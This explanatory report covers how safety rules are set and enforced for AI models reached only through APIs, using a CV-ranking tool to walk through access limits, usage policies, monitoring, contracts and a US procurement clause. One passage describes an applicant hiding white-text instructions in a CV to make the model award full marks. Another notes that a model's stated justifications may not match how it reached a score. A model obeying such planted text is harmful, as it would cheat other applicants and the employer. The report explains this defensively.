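# Setting and enforcing safety standards for AI models that customers reach only through an API

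## What an API lets a customer see and change, and who stands on each side of it

An application programming interface, or API, lets one computer program send requests to another and receive answers. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their most capable AI models this way. The customer's software sends text to a server, which runs the model and sends text back. Most organisations that build on or use a leading model therefore never have a copy of it. They still need it to be safe for the job they give it, and so do the people that job affects. Who can set safety requirements, how anyone can check them, and who answers for harm all depend on what each party can see and change.

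API customers do not get the weights, the very large set of numbers that makes up a modern AI model. The developer adjusts these numbers step by step during training until the model produces useful output. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model, look inside it while it runs, retrain it and keep it indefinitely. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that weights are both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does practical work. An API lets customers use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane compares the API to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

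He favors lending a model over publishing it partly because he thinks no partial release can allow good uses while preventing bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final piece of code that produces text, because its output was often offensive. The chatbot was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully. A developer also cannot recall published weights, and anyone who has them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Through an API, the developer can make customers log in, monitor what they do, shut out those who break the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. However, the barrier that keeps customers from removing a safeguard also keeps honest customers from examining it.

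Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, list several kinds of access: sampling (sending inputs and reading outputs), fine-tuning (further training on extra data), inspecting and modifying. They note that a developer can grant different kinds to different groups. An ordinary API customer gets sampling and sometimes fine-tuning, while a government institute or an outside auditor may get more. The limits on customers are therefore largely the developer's choice rather than a technical constraint.

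### A CV-ranking tool and the firms behind it

Suppose a software firm builds a tool that ranks CVs. It has no model of its own, so it buys API access to one. A retailer subscribes to the tool and uses it to sort 20,000 job applications a year.

The developer is the company that trained the model and holds its weights. The integrator is the software firm, which builds a product on another company's model and offers it under its own name. The deployer is the retailer, which uses that product in its own work. The retailer's recruiters are the users, and the applicants are affected by the result but have no part in producing it. Often there is also a host, a cloud company that runs the developer's model and sells access to it, as Amazon's cloud division, AWS, does through its Bedrock service.

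Other writers use different names for these roles. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the integrator and "user" for the retailer, and statutes use their own terms. One company can also fill several roles. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) notes that OpenAI supplies both the GPT models and ChatGPT, whereas Microsoft builds Copilot on OpenAI's models. A retailer with its own programmers could be both integrator and deployer.

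### One application, from the retailer's screen to the model and back

A recruiter opens a vacancy for a store manager and asks the tool to rank the new applicants. The recruiter sees the CVs and then a ranked list. The screen doesn't have to show the instructions behind the ranking or the name of the model.

For each applicant, the integrator's software builds a request that specifies a model version, the model's effort level and the maximum length of the answer, and includes the text of the CV and the job advertisement. The request also contains a system prompt, the standing instructions that the customer gives the model before any other input. Here the customer might use it to ask for a score from 0 to 100 on relevant experience and to tell the model to disregard age. The integrator can read everything it sends and all the text it gets back.

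Who else can read the text depends on the route it takes to the model. If the integrator calls the developer directly, the developer receives all of it. By default, OpenAI logs prompts, responses and the output of its automatic classifiers for up to 30 days to enforce its usage policies, the contractual rules on what customers may do with its models. It does not train on this data unless the customer opts in. With one request per application, a 30-day log would cover roughly 1,600 of the retailer's applicants at any moment. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the log, with narrow exceptions. OpenAI decides whom to approve, and approved customers become responsible for making sure their own users follow the policies.

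If the integrator goes through a host, the developer may see none of its traffic. On Bedrock, according to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the developer's model into accounts that AWS runs and the developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to logs, prompts or answers. AWS does the monitoring instead. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models, and all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days. AWS staff may review the flagged Claude traffic, but AWS does not share what it retains with the developers. An integrator that buys through a host has a contract with the host and, Schnurr notes, may have none with the developer.

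A developer can still set terms for requests it never sees. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models that the company considers riskier if misused. Anthropic requires data from these models to be retained for at least 30 days on every platform, including cloud hosts, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption for their internal applications, which Anthropic may withdraw, and the company is introducing an option to keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. OpenAI is trying to detect misuse without retaining data. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that OpenAI was testing a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. Because both arrangements look for misuse, they would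 probably not detect that an honest retailer's tool ranks applicants badly.

When current models run, they often generate intermediate text, known as reasoning, before the answer. The integrator pays for this text but can't read it. OpenAI reports how many tokens (the chunks of text by which it bills) the reasoning used, and in some modes returns an encrypted block that the integrator can send back with the next request but can't open. Anthropic returns at most a summary, and on many models omits even that by default. The integrator can ask the model to include a justification for each score in its answer. The justification will read plausibly, but Reed and colleagues warn that it need not reflect how the model arrived at the score.

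The model's answer goes back to the integrator, whose software turns it into the applicant's place on the list. Only the retailer knows whether a recruiter reads every CV or just the top thirty, who gets an interview, and who turns out to be good at the job. The applicant sees an invitation or a refusal.

### What the customer controls

The integrator and the retailer both count as customers here because neither has the model's weights. The integrator has most of the controls described below, and the retailer gets them only to the extent that the integrator passes them on.

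| Action | Open to an API customer? | In the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Write a system prompt | Yes | The integrator states the criteria and what to disregard |
| Choose a model version | Yes, among those still on sale | The integrator tests one dated version and stays on it for a while |
| Add filters (separate software that checks inputs or outputs) | Yes | The software strips names and photographs, and rejects answers that contain no score |
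| Fine-tune the model | Sometimes | The integrator supplies past CVs with expert scores |
| Inspect internal activity | No | The integrator cannot see which parts of a CV moved the score |
| Verify the training data | No | The integrator has only the developer's description |
| Keep a copy | No | The tool stops working if access ends |
| Stop a change or a retirement | No | The integrator can only move to another model and test again |

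A pinned version is a dated version of a model that the developer promises to keep serving unchanged for a stated time, which gives the integrator something stable to test. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months' notice for specialised variants. Notice for a preview model may be as short as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods.

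Fine-tuning is the deepest change that a customer can make through an API, but customers cannot count on keeping access to it. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes the service for Google's models. OpenAI is winding down its self-serve version. It closed the service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. OpenAI also shuts down a fine-tuned model when it shuts down the base model, so customers can lose models they paid to fine-tune.

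### The accountability horizon

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a given actor cannot see. A firm generally knows the parties it deals with directly, and perhaps the parties those deal with in turn. Further along, it may not know who is involved or where the data goes. When the integrator buys through a host, the retailer knows the integrator and may know which model the tool uses. The developer knows the host but may not know that the retailer exists.

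Even if every firm knew all the others, the problem would remain, because the firms also hold different kinds of information. A risk assessment of the CV tool needs facts about how the developer built and tested the model, which the customer lacks, and facts about how the retailer hires, which the developer lacks. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no actor knows or controls enough of both the model and its use to assess the risks reliably, and they doubt that regulation built on risk management suits such chains at all.

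Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the firm at the end of the chain may never learn of a risk, and each could plausibly arise in hiring. The developer might have found that scores change with an applicant's name and kept the finding confidential. It might never have tested for this. Or two components that don't look faulty by themselves might cause a fault together, as when the integrator's software cuts long CVs short and the model treats the missing years as a gap in employment.

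More diligence by the developer would only partly help. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, observe that the same model can be used for hiring, lending, children's stories, legal drafting and programming, each with its own dangers, and that the builders of a base model may not know how others will adapt it. A general-purpose model has no single task to be measured against, unlike a purpose-built CV scorer, which anyone with the right data can test.

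A developer with 30 days of prompts could read them, and a system prompt that asks for scores on CVs leaves little doubt about the use. This weakens the starker accounts of the mismatch and suggests that developers' ignorance is partly a choice and partly a result of the privacy that customers ask for. Cobbe and colleagues accept that identity checks on customers and monitoring of use extend the horizon, though only by a step or two. The prompts would not show whether the retailer rejects everyone who scores below 60 without reading their CVs, which largely determines how much damage a wrong score does. The customer's ignorance is also partial, since an integrator can run thousands of invented CVs through the model and learn a good deal about its behaviour, though not what causes it.

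Bargaining does little to close the remaining gap, because an integrator's whole product may depend on a developer that has many customers and depends little on any one of them. Cobbe and colleagues describe how providers usually offer standard contracts on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, disclaiming liability for what happens through the service and reserving the right to change or withdraw the service. Meanwhile, a bias in the shared model reaches every application built on it.

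Researchers disagree about where duties should fall. Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and their effects, because rules for the model itself have to ignore the details that make a particular use dangerous. Cobbe and colleagues fear that making downstream firms answer for design and training will shield the companies that did that work. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible but give suppliers a share based on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This last approach seems the most workable of the three for the CV tool, provided someone can establish who knew what.

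### Four ways to make a requirement bind

Cobbe and colleagues use "accountability" to mean that an actor gives an account of its conduct to a forum that can judge it and impose consequences. For a model behind an API, the forum can be the other party to a contract, an authority enforcing a statute, the firm's existing supervisor, or a court hearing a claim.

A contract is the quickest way to enforce a standard, because the host or the developer can cut off a customer without going to anyone else. For example, AWS may email a customer to ask how it uses a model, and may suspend access if the customer breaks the terms or does not reply. The retailer can also write demands into its agreement with the integrator. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so a developer cannot use one against an integrator with which it has no agreement.

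A statute applies to firms whether or not they have dealt with one another. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats the use of AI in hiring as high-risk and attaches duties to it. Enforcement depends on an authority having the staff and legal power to obtain evidence, much of which is stored on the developer's servers.

Under supervision, the regulator has a continuing relationship with the firm and can ask questions before anything goes wrong. A bank that bought the same CV tool would have a financial supervisor interested in how the bank controls its suppliers, but a retailer usually has no equivalent supervisor.

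Liability is settled after the event, when a rejected applicant brings a claim and a court decides who pays. The prospect of paying may make all the firms more careful, but the claimant, who saw only the refusal, has to show what happened along the chain of firms that produced it. An applicant who complains after two months may find that the developer deleted its log after 30 days, and that only the integrator's or the retailer's own records can show what the model returned.

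## The rules developers set for their customers

A developer's first means of control over its API customers is the contract. OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporate the company's usage policies, so a business accepts those policies when it signs up. Anthropic has commercial terms for API customers and emails those customers when it changes the terms or its usage policy. An integrator whose CV tool breaks the usage policy therefore breaches its contract and can lose access.

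Shevlane calls the wider arrangement structured access and splits its controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use a model and for what. Modification controls stop people from altering or copying the model to get around the use controls. Use controls can be technical or procedural. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could turn away customers who plan to offer diagnoses, rather than remove medical texts from the training data. Laboratories that print DNA to order similarly screen orders in case someone is building a weapon.

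Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Outside firms needed OpenAI's approval to launch products built on it. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company dropped that requirement in October 2022. In November it also stopped requiring firms to register their applications, and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. A firm with a CV tool built on GPT-3 would have needed approval in 2021, but it could start selling a successor today without telling OpenAI about it.

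### What the policies require in hiring

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models for child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, malware, fraud or the promotion of terrorism. They differ more on politics, sex and policing, so one developer may accept a customer that another refuses. OpenAI bans political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic bans deceptive campaign material, but in November 2026 it dropped its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. Anthropic forbids all erotic chat, whereas OpenAI's rules on sexual content focus on violence, lack of consent and minors. Anthropic's general policy forbids using its models to suggest whom the police should arrest, while OpenAI may approve law enforcement uses after a review.

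Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and OpenAI's policies all allow AI in hiring, but each attaches conditions, which appear below as written.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the condition | Automating high-stakes steps that materially affect a person | "Screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates", and decisions on hiring, promotion, pay and discipline | Automated decisions with a material detrimental effect on a person's rights |
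| Human involvement | Human review | Meaningful review, before the customer acts, by someone with relevant training or experience and the authority to change the result | Human supervision |
| Notice to the applicant | No requirement | The customer must disclose the use of AI but need not name the model | No requirement |

Suppose 400 people apply for a vacancy and the recruiter reads only the 30 top-ranked CVs. The ranking has then ruled out the other 370 applicants. Under Google's wording, the retailer could argue that a recruiter who picks from a ranked list is supervising the process. That argument is harder to make under OpenAI's condition, which covers any step that materially affects someone's interests. Anthropic's rule applies to the ranking, so a qualified person has to review it before the retailer acts on it. Anthropic waives this review for some decisions wholly in a person's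 favour, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for any hiring decision.

Anthropic does not specify how long a meaningful review takes. Spending five minutes on each of the retailer's 20,000 applications would take about 1,670 hours a year, roughly the work of one full-time recruiter. Spending thirty seconds on each would take 167 hours, and much of the tool's commercial appeal depends on the retailer choosing something closer to that. The integrator might also try to redesign the tool to summarise CVs without scoring them, since Anthropic exempts internal summaries that are not themselves the final recommendation, although a slanted summary could influence a recruiter almost as much as a low score.

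Anthropic's requirements probably did not cover the CV tool before November 2026. In August 2025 Anthropic had said that they applied to outputs shown to consumers and not to dealings between businesses, and the integrator is a software firm that sells scores to a retailer. The current requirements apply to anyone who uses the model to make such a recommendation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its changes as clarifications, but this one gives the integrator a new duty.

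OpenAI also forbids customers to use its models' outputs, expressly including scores and rankings, to train a model intended as a substitute for its own. It argues that such training can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. An integrator that wanted to depend less on OpenAI would risk breaking this rule if it saved a year of CV scores and trained a small scoring model on them, even though its own model would be easier to inspect and OpenAI could not withdraw it.

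### Whose instructions the model follows

Developers also train their models to give some instructions priority over others, so that a customer cannot cancel the developer's rules with a line in the system prompt. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the developer's rules first, then the customer's system prompt, then the user's messages. OpenAI describes this order in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and Anthropic describes it in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Where nobody has given an instruction, the model uses default behaviour, which the customer can tighten or loosen within the developer's limits.

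The integrator could tighten the defaults by telling the model only to score CVs and never to comment on an applicant's health, or loosen them by asking for blunt criticism. It could not authorise the model to mark women down, because Anthropic's ban on discrimination outranks anything in the system prompt.

Both companies want the model to treat the text of a CV as material to assess, not as instructions to follow, even if an applicant has hidden a line in white type telling it to award full marks. Models learn in training which instructions take priority, but they sometimes get this wrong, so integrators still need their own filters.

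Applicants have no place in the ranking either. Anthropic wants Claude to keep certain protections for users whatever the customer asks, such as not denying that it is an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. But in the CV tool, the user is the recruiter. The applicant never interacts with the model and has to rely on the developer's general rules against discrimination and harm.

### From identity checks to suspension

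Developers can begin enforcing their rules before a customer sends its first request. In 2025 OpenAI started to require a government-issued identity document from organisations that wanted API access to some of its advanced models. Anthropic forbids customers to open a new account to get around a ban or to pass access to anyone it has banned. Without an identity check, a banned customer needs little more than a new email address to return. Such a check does not help anyone judge a CV tool, whose maker is probably willing to give its name.

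Once a customer starts sending requests, automated systems look for signs of misuse and staff examine some of what the systems find. Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, gives examples such as fraud, non-consensual intimate images and attempts to defeat safety protections. Most of these leave evidence in the text that passes through the API, but a recruiter who never opens the rejected CVs leaves no evidence there. The developer could ask the integrator how the retailer reviews the scores, but none of the three policies provides for a routine check of this kind.

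When Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, slow or limit its access, suspend it or terminate it. Google notifies customers of confirmed violations and may restrict their use after repeated ones. OpenAI may withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. The policies do not set how many warnings a customer gets before stronger action or how long it has to correct a violation. If the developer suspended the integrator, the CV tool would stop working at once for the retailer and every other client, including those that had followed the rules.

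For some work in cybersecurity and biology, developers check the customer before they lift a restriction. Anthropic's safeguards block certain outputs as the model produces them. Anthropic recognises that this can also block legitimate customers, since a firm hired to test a network asks for much the same help as someone planning to break into it. Such customers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI grants exceptions to its policies case by case, each limited to a particular partner, use and set of conditions.

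Some restrictions cover a whole model. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the US government. On the same day in June 2026, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5, which it had effectively banned two weeks earlier, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Developers have not applied this kind of vetting to hiring, so the integrator can rank 20,000 people a year without special verification.

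### What privacy options and resale hide from the developer

This monitoring requires someone to see the traffic. If the integrator has zero data retention, a developer that receives a complaint in March generally cannot read February's prompts. If the integrator buys through Bedrock, AWS monitors the traffic. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI stated in November 2026 that it monitors its models across most internal and external uses, so some external uses may not be monitored.

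When a company resells access to a model, the developer may not know who is using it. A model router, for example, forwards customers' requests to one of several developers' models, and the developer sees the router's account. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required services that give third parties direct access to its models to get its approval first. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026) that approved services must apply safeguards consistent with OpenAI's, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale and applies its usage policy to customers who come through cloud providers and authorised resellers.

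Four years after dropping prior approval, OpenAI has brought it back for the businesses that can most easily conceal other customers. The CV tool does not need approval, because OpenAI exempts applications that only use a model to power their own features. OpenAI can no more see the retailer's recruiters than it can see a router's customers, but the recruiters can use the model only for what the integrator's software allows.

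### Two reviews from 2024 and what has changed since

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, examined developers' public policies twice in 2024. Its first review, *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, published in February, called the safety requirements for API customers "almost nonexistent". Developers trained their models to refuse harmful content, but this did not stop customers from using harmless-looking content in harmful ways. Developers had policies against such uses, but outsiders could not tell whether anyone enforced them. The think tank pointed to OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace for customised chatbots. Hundreds of "AI girlfriend" bots appeared there within two days of its opening, although OpenAI had banned bots dedicated to romantic companionship.

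The second review, *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards*, came six months later and covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. None had made the changes the think tank recommended. All six offered safety tools, but only Microsoft reviewed customers before letting them weaken its abuse monitoring, and it considered only seven narrow uses. Complaints about Snapchat's chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, went to Snapchat rather than OpenAI. A customer that breaks the developer's rules has no incentive to pass such complaints on.

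Both reviews relied on published material, so they could not establish how often developers suspended customers in private. The description "almost nonexistent" was also too harsh by the time of the second review, because Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June, already set requirements for high-risk uses. The criticism of enforcement is more convincing, because a requirement for human review protects applicants only if someone makes sure the review happens, and the policies of late 2026 still contain no evidence that anyone does.

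The rules have become much clearer. In early 2024 the think tank described Anthropic's policy as barely a page long. The current policy lists eleven high-risk areas for AI recommendations and gives exclusions and examples for each kind of duty. The think tank also wanted every application to have safeguards that stay on unless the customer applies to loosen them. Such safeguards now exist for parts of cybersecurity and biology.

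Published enforcement figures have improved a little. In 2024 the think tank found that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Anthropic did not disclose how many violations they detected, while OpenAI had published a report on influence operations only. Since 2025 Anthropic has published counts of banned accounts and appeals in its Transparency Hub. For the CV tool, a useful count would separate businesses on the API from individual chatbot users and give the reasons for the bans. Anthropic also describes particular cases of abuse, such as propaganda offices using Claude to run networks of fake accounts, but these cases cannot show how much misuse goes undetected.

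The ways for affected people to report problems have changed least. Anthropic gives an email address for complaints about biased or harmful outputs, and OpenAI promises a simple way to report misuse. Neither company's usage policy requires customers to forward the complaints they receive. Anthropic also lets the retailer withhold the model's name, so an applicant who learns that AI ranked the CVs still won't know which developer to write to.

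### Private rules and the power to act at once

One objection to this system is that a few companies write the rules, enforce them and judge disputes about them, with no appeal to anyone else. OpenAI and Google both let customers appeal, but the appeal goes to the company that imposed the penalty. Applicants have no account with these companies, so they have nothing to appeal, even when a rule meant to protect them has failed.

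The companies can also tighten or loosen the rules at will. When Anthropic extended its hiring requirements, it also removed journalism from its list of high-risk uses, Rijo reported. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for government customers, within limits that led to its dispute with the Pentagon. Developers also have a financial reason to be lenient with customers. The Center for American Progress pointed out that much of the developers' growth was likely to come from the businesses they were supposed to police.

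Outsiders who test the models for safety may break the developers' rules. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, published a complaint from researchers that independent safety testers risked bans or even legal action under developers' terms. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for protection. OpenAI's policies still prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids attempts to bypass its safeguards without prior authorisation. OpenAI allows evaluation and benchmarking, which might cover a researcher who sends the model invented CVs to look for bias, but the policy is unclear on this.

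The usual reply is that nobody but the developer can act so quickly on so many customers. Anthropic's new hiring requirements took effect 35 days after it published them, wherever its customers were, and a legislature would have needed far longer to impose similar requirements in even one country. A developer can also cut off a customer while an attack is under way. But a developer's rules bind only its own customers, so a political consultancy that OpenAI refuses can try Anthropic or download a model whose weights are public.

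The reply is most convincing for malware and weapons, where the damage can be fast and the evidence is often in the prompts. It is much weaker for hiring, where unfair rankings do their harm over months and the evidence is mostly in the retailer's records. An outside body therefore has time to hear both sides, and there is little reason to leave the judgment to the developer.

Shevlane anticipated the concern about concentrated power and answered that developers could hand decisions about access to others, or governments could regulate them. In June 2026 the US government took over some of those decisions. O'Brien reported that the executive order behind the new vetting framework called developers' participation voluntary and that the framework was still incomplete. OpenAI objected to government approval as a long-term default. Customers the government left off the approved list needed reasons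 and a way to contest the decision as much as customers OpenAI had suspended.

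## Contracts and government purchasing

Contracts can bind suppliers too. A buyer can refuse to sign until the supplier agrees to show test results, report faults or help the buyer switch to another product later. Whether the supplier agrees depends mostly on how much it wants the sale. If ranking one CV costs the integrator two cents in API fees, the retailer's 20,000 applications bring the developer $400 a year, and no developer will renegotiate its terms for that amount. The retailer matters more to the integrator, which may well accept changes. But the integrator must then meet its new obligations using a model it buys on the developer's standard terms.

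The law firm Baker Botts describes a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A draft federal clause would have made the company certify that its AI provider met a long list of requirements, even though the company had clicked to accept the provider's API agreement and could not negotiate it.

Large buyers have more room to negotiate a provider's terms. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The usage policy for the Pentagon's work had fewer restrictions than Anthropic's commercial policy and permitted offensive cyber operations. When the two sides disagreed about the remaining limits, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an under secretary of war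 spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract wording.

### What each clause can achieve without the weights

If the retailer had enough leverage to write its own terms into its agreement with the integrator, it would probably start with permitted use. It would ask for the right to use the tool for all its vacancies and a promise that the integrator will not train models on applicants' CVs. The integrator can keep that promise without seeing the weights. But it cannot grant more than the developer's usage policy allows, so if the developer requires human review, the retailer and the integrator cannot agree to skip it. Permission in the contract also will not make the model perform a task that the developer has trained it to refuse.

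The integrator can run pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name through the tool and show the retailer the scores. These scores are better evidence for the retailer than a general benchmark because they cover the whole tool, including the system prompt and filters. The retailer should also ask for the right to run its own tests, since the integrator chooses which results to show. The developer's internal results are unavailable unless the developer shares them, though EU law requires written agreements on information in some supply chains.

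An integrator can easily promise notice of changes to the parts it controls, such as its prompt, its filters and its choice of model version. For changes to the model itself, it can only pass on what the developer announces. OpenAI can retire a preview model on two weeks' notice, so an integrator that builds on one cannot safely promise the retailer thirty days.

Under an incident clause, the reporting deadline usually runs from when the supplier learns of the problem. If the integrator discovers on Monday that its software has been dropping the second page of every CV, it can tell the retailer by Thursday. But if the developer finds a fault in the model and tells nobody, the integrator has nothing to report and does not breach the clause.

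A right to audit lets the retailer inspect the system prompt, the record of model versions, the stored scores and any complaints. The retailer can then catch an integrator that has quietly switched to a cheaper model. It cannot find out what inside the model produced a low score, or enter the developer's premises unless the developer has agreed to that with the integrator.

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses, for example if a rejected applicant sues. It requires no technical access, and it gives the integrator a financial reason to test. But it pays only after the harm, and a small software firm may not have the money. If the developer's standard terms exclude liability, the integrator cannot pass the cost on to the developer.

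Exit terms let the retailer leave without penalty if the tool fails a test, take its records in a usable format, and have the integrator delete the CVs. The retailer cannot take the model with it. If replacing the tool would take six months, the retailer will hesitate to leave even when it has good grounds.

A buyer can try to bind the developer with a flowdown clause, a contract term that a supplier must repeat in its contracts with its own suppliers. This works until a supplier has enough bargaining power to refuse the clause, and for the CV tool that supplier is the developer or the host. The retailer might do better to require the integrator to pick a model whose standard terms already include what the retailer needs.

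### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other US federal agencies can buy through. On 6 March 2026 it published a draft clause, 552.239-7001, for its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of suppliers with pre-agreed prices. The law firm Baker Botts expected suppliers on the schedule, including AI companies, to have 60 days to accept the clause or lose their place.

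The March draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It barred the system from refusing tasks because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and it took precedence over conflicting terms of service. A developer that banned the use of its model for surveillance could not have enforced that ban against a federal customer. According to Baker Botts, the no-refusal rule did not require retraining and was aimed at system prompts, filters and restrictions on use. The firm also thought the rule conflicted with the draft's requirement for truthful answers, because developers often make a model refuse in areas where they have found it unreliable.

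After industry objected, GSA published a new draft of its proposed AI contract clause on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) and *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describe the main changes.

| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that a contractor provides to the government or uses to perform a contract | Large language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or incidental uses |
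| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | The work defined in the contract or order |
| Suppliers' duties | The contractor answers for every AI service provider | Four supplier roles, each with its own flowdown clause |
| Foreign components | Banned | Allowed if incidental and free of security or foreign-control risks |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | The contractor must ensure it |
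| Cost of removing a system after termination for bias | No cap | A cap, and a chance to fix the problem first |

Lawyers disagree about whether the no-refusal rule survived. Pullin and colleagues write that GSA removed it together with the broad licence. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, list it among the provisions that stayed, but say it cannot require retraining or changes to the weights. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, also read the June text as keeping it. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that the clause still takes precedence over conflicting commercial terms. If the rule survived, an agency could make a contractor remove a filter that blocked a lawful request, but could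 do nothing about a refusal trained into the model. The narrower licence helps developers either way, since an agency that buys a tool to summarise letters no longer gains the right to use it for every lawful purpose.

If a federal agency bought the CV tool under the June draft, the developer would be the "LLM developer" and the cloud host the "LLM system operator". The software firm would be both the "LLM system integrator", because it writes the system prompt, and the "LLM service provider", because it delivers the finished tool. As the prime contractor, the firm that signs with the government, it would have to put the matching flowdown clauses into its contracts with the developer and the host, or get a statement from each that it had implemented the requirements. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the software firm would also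 have to name every model it used and every firm in the four roles within 120 days of starting work, unless the contract set another date. This would tell the agency which firms were in the chain, information the retailer may not have.

The firm would have 72 hours to report an incident affecting government data or a supplier it knew to be breaking the clause. It would have to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model, and to report any change that made the output more biased or weakened the safeguards within seven days of identifying it. An agency might therefore hear that someone had copied job applicants' CVs sooner than it would hear that a new model version had started marking down older applicants.

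The June draft does not require suppliers to disclose weights, source code or trade secrets. GSA would instead check outputs for bias, truthfulness and safety, using automated tests that it could run at any time without telling the contractor which questions it uses. These tests are probably the strongest check in the clause because they do not depend on a supplier's own account. GSA would have to reveal its methods only if it acted on the results. Letson and colleagues point out that both drafts keep the tests secret, so a contractor could hardly prepare for them or challenge them in advance.

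The draft would also require the model to summarise its reasoning from input to output for auditors, but the summary might not show how the model actually reached a score. Another requirement calls for controls that stop suppliers' staff from viewing government data. These would protect applicants' privacy, but they would also prevent the developer's staff from reading prompts flagged for misuse.

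Contractors objected most to the duty to control their suppliers. BSA, a software industry association, told GSA that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to model developers. Pullin and colleagues note that a developer may have no contract with the government and may not know that a federal contractor uses its model. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the flowdown duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such a developer may have no contract with the integrator that could include the clause.

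GSA's size might persuade the large API developers to sign, especially if most integrators asked for the same terms. That depends on how much the developers value federal sales. Baker Botts warned that companies earning only a small part of their revenue from the government might leave, and that agencies would then have to buy from less capable suppliers. Until the developers sign, the integrator would be at risk. Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, a contractor that knowingly bills for work that breaks an important requirement can owe three times the damages. Baker Botts expected claims to target the firm with the contract, even if the developer was at fault.

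A government clause can also discourage what others consider safety work. The March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as examples of forbidden "ideological dogmas", and Baker Botts feared that agencies might treat a company's work against demographic bias as a breach. For the CV tool, that work could have included the tests with changed names. The June draft dropped the examples but kept the ban on ideological manipulation.

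The clause is still a draft. The General Services Administration's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) took comments until 3 August and described them as feedback before any further step, such as formal rulemaking.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The March draft appeared in the same week as the Pentagon's sanctions against Anthropic, and Baker Botts saw the draft as a general version of the demand that led to the sanctions. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions for a new military platform and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

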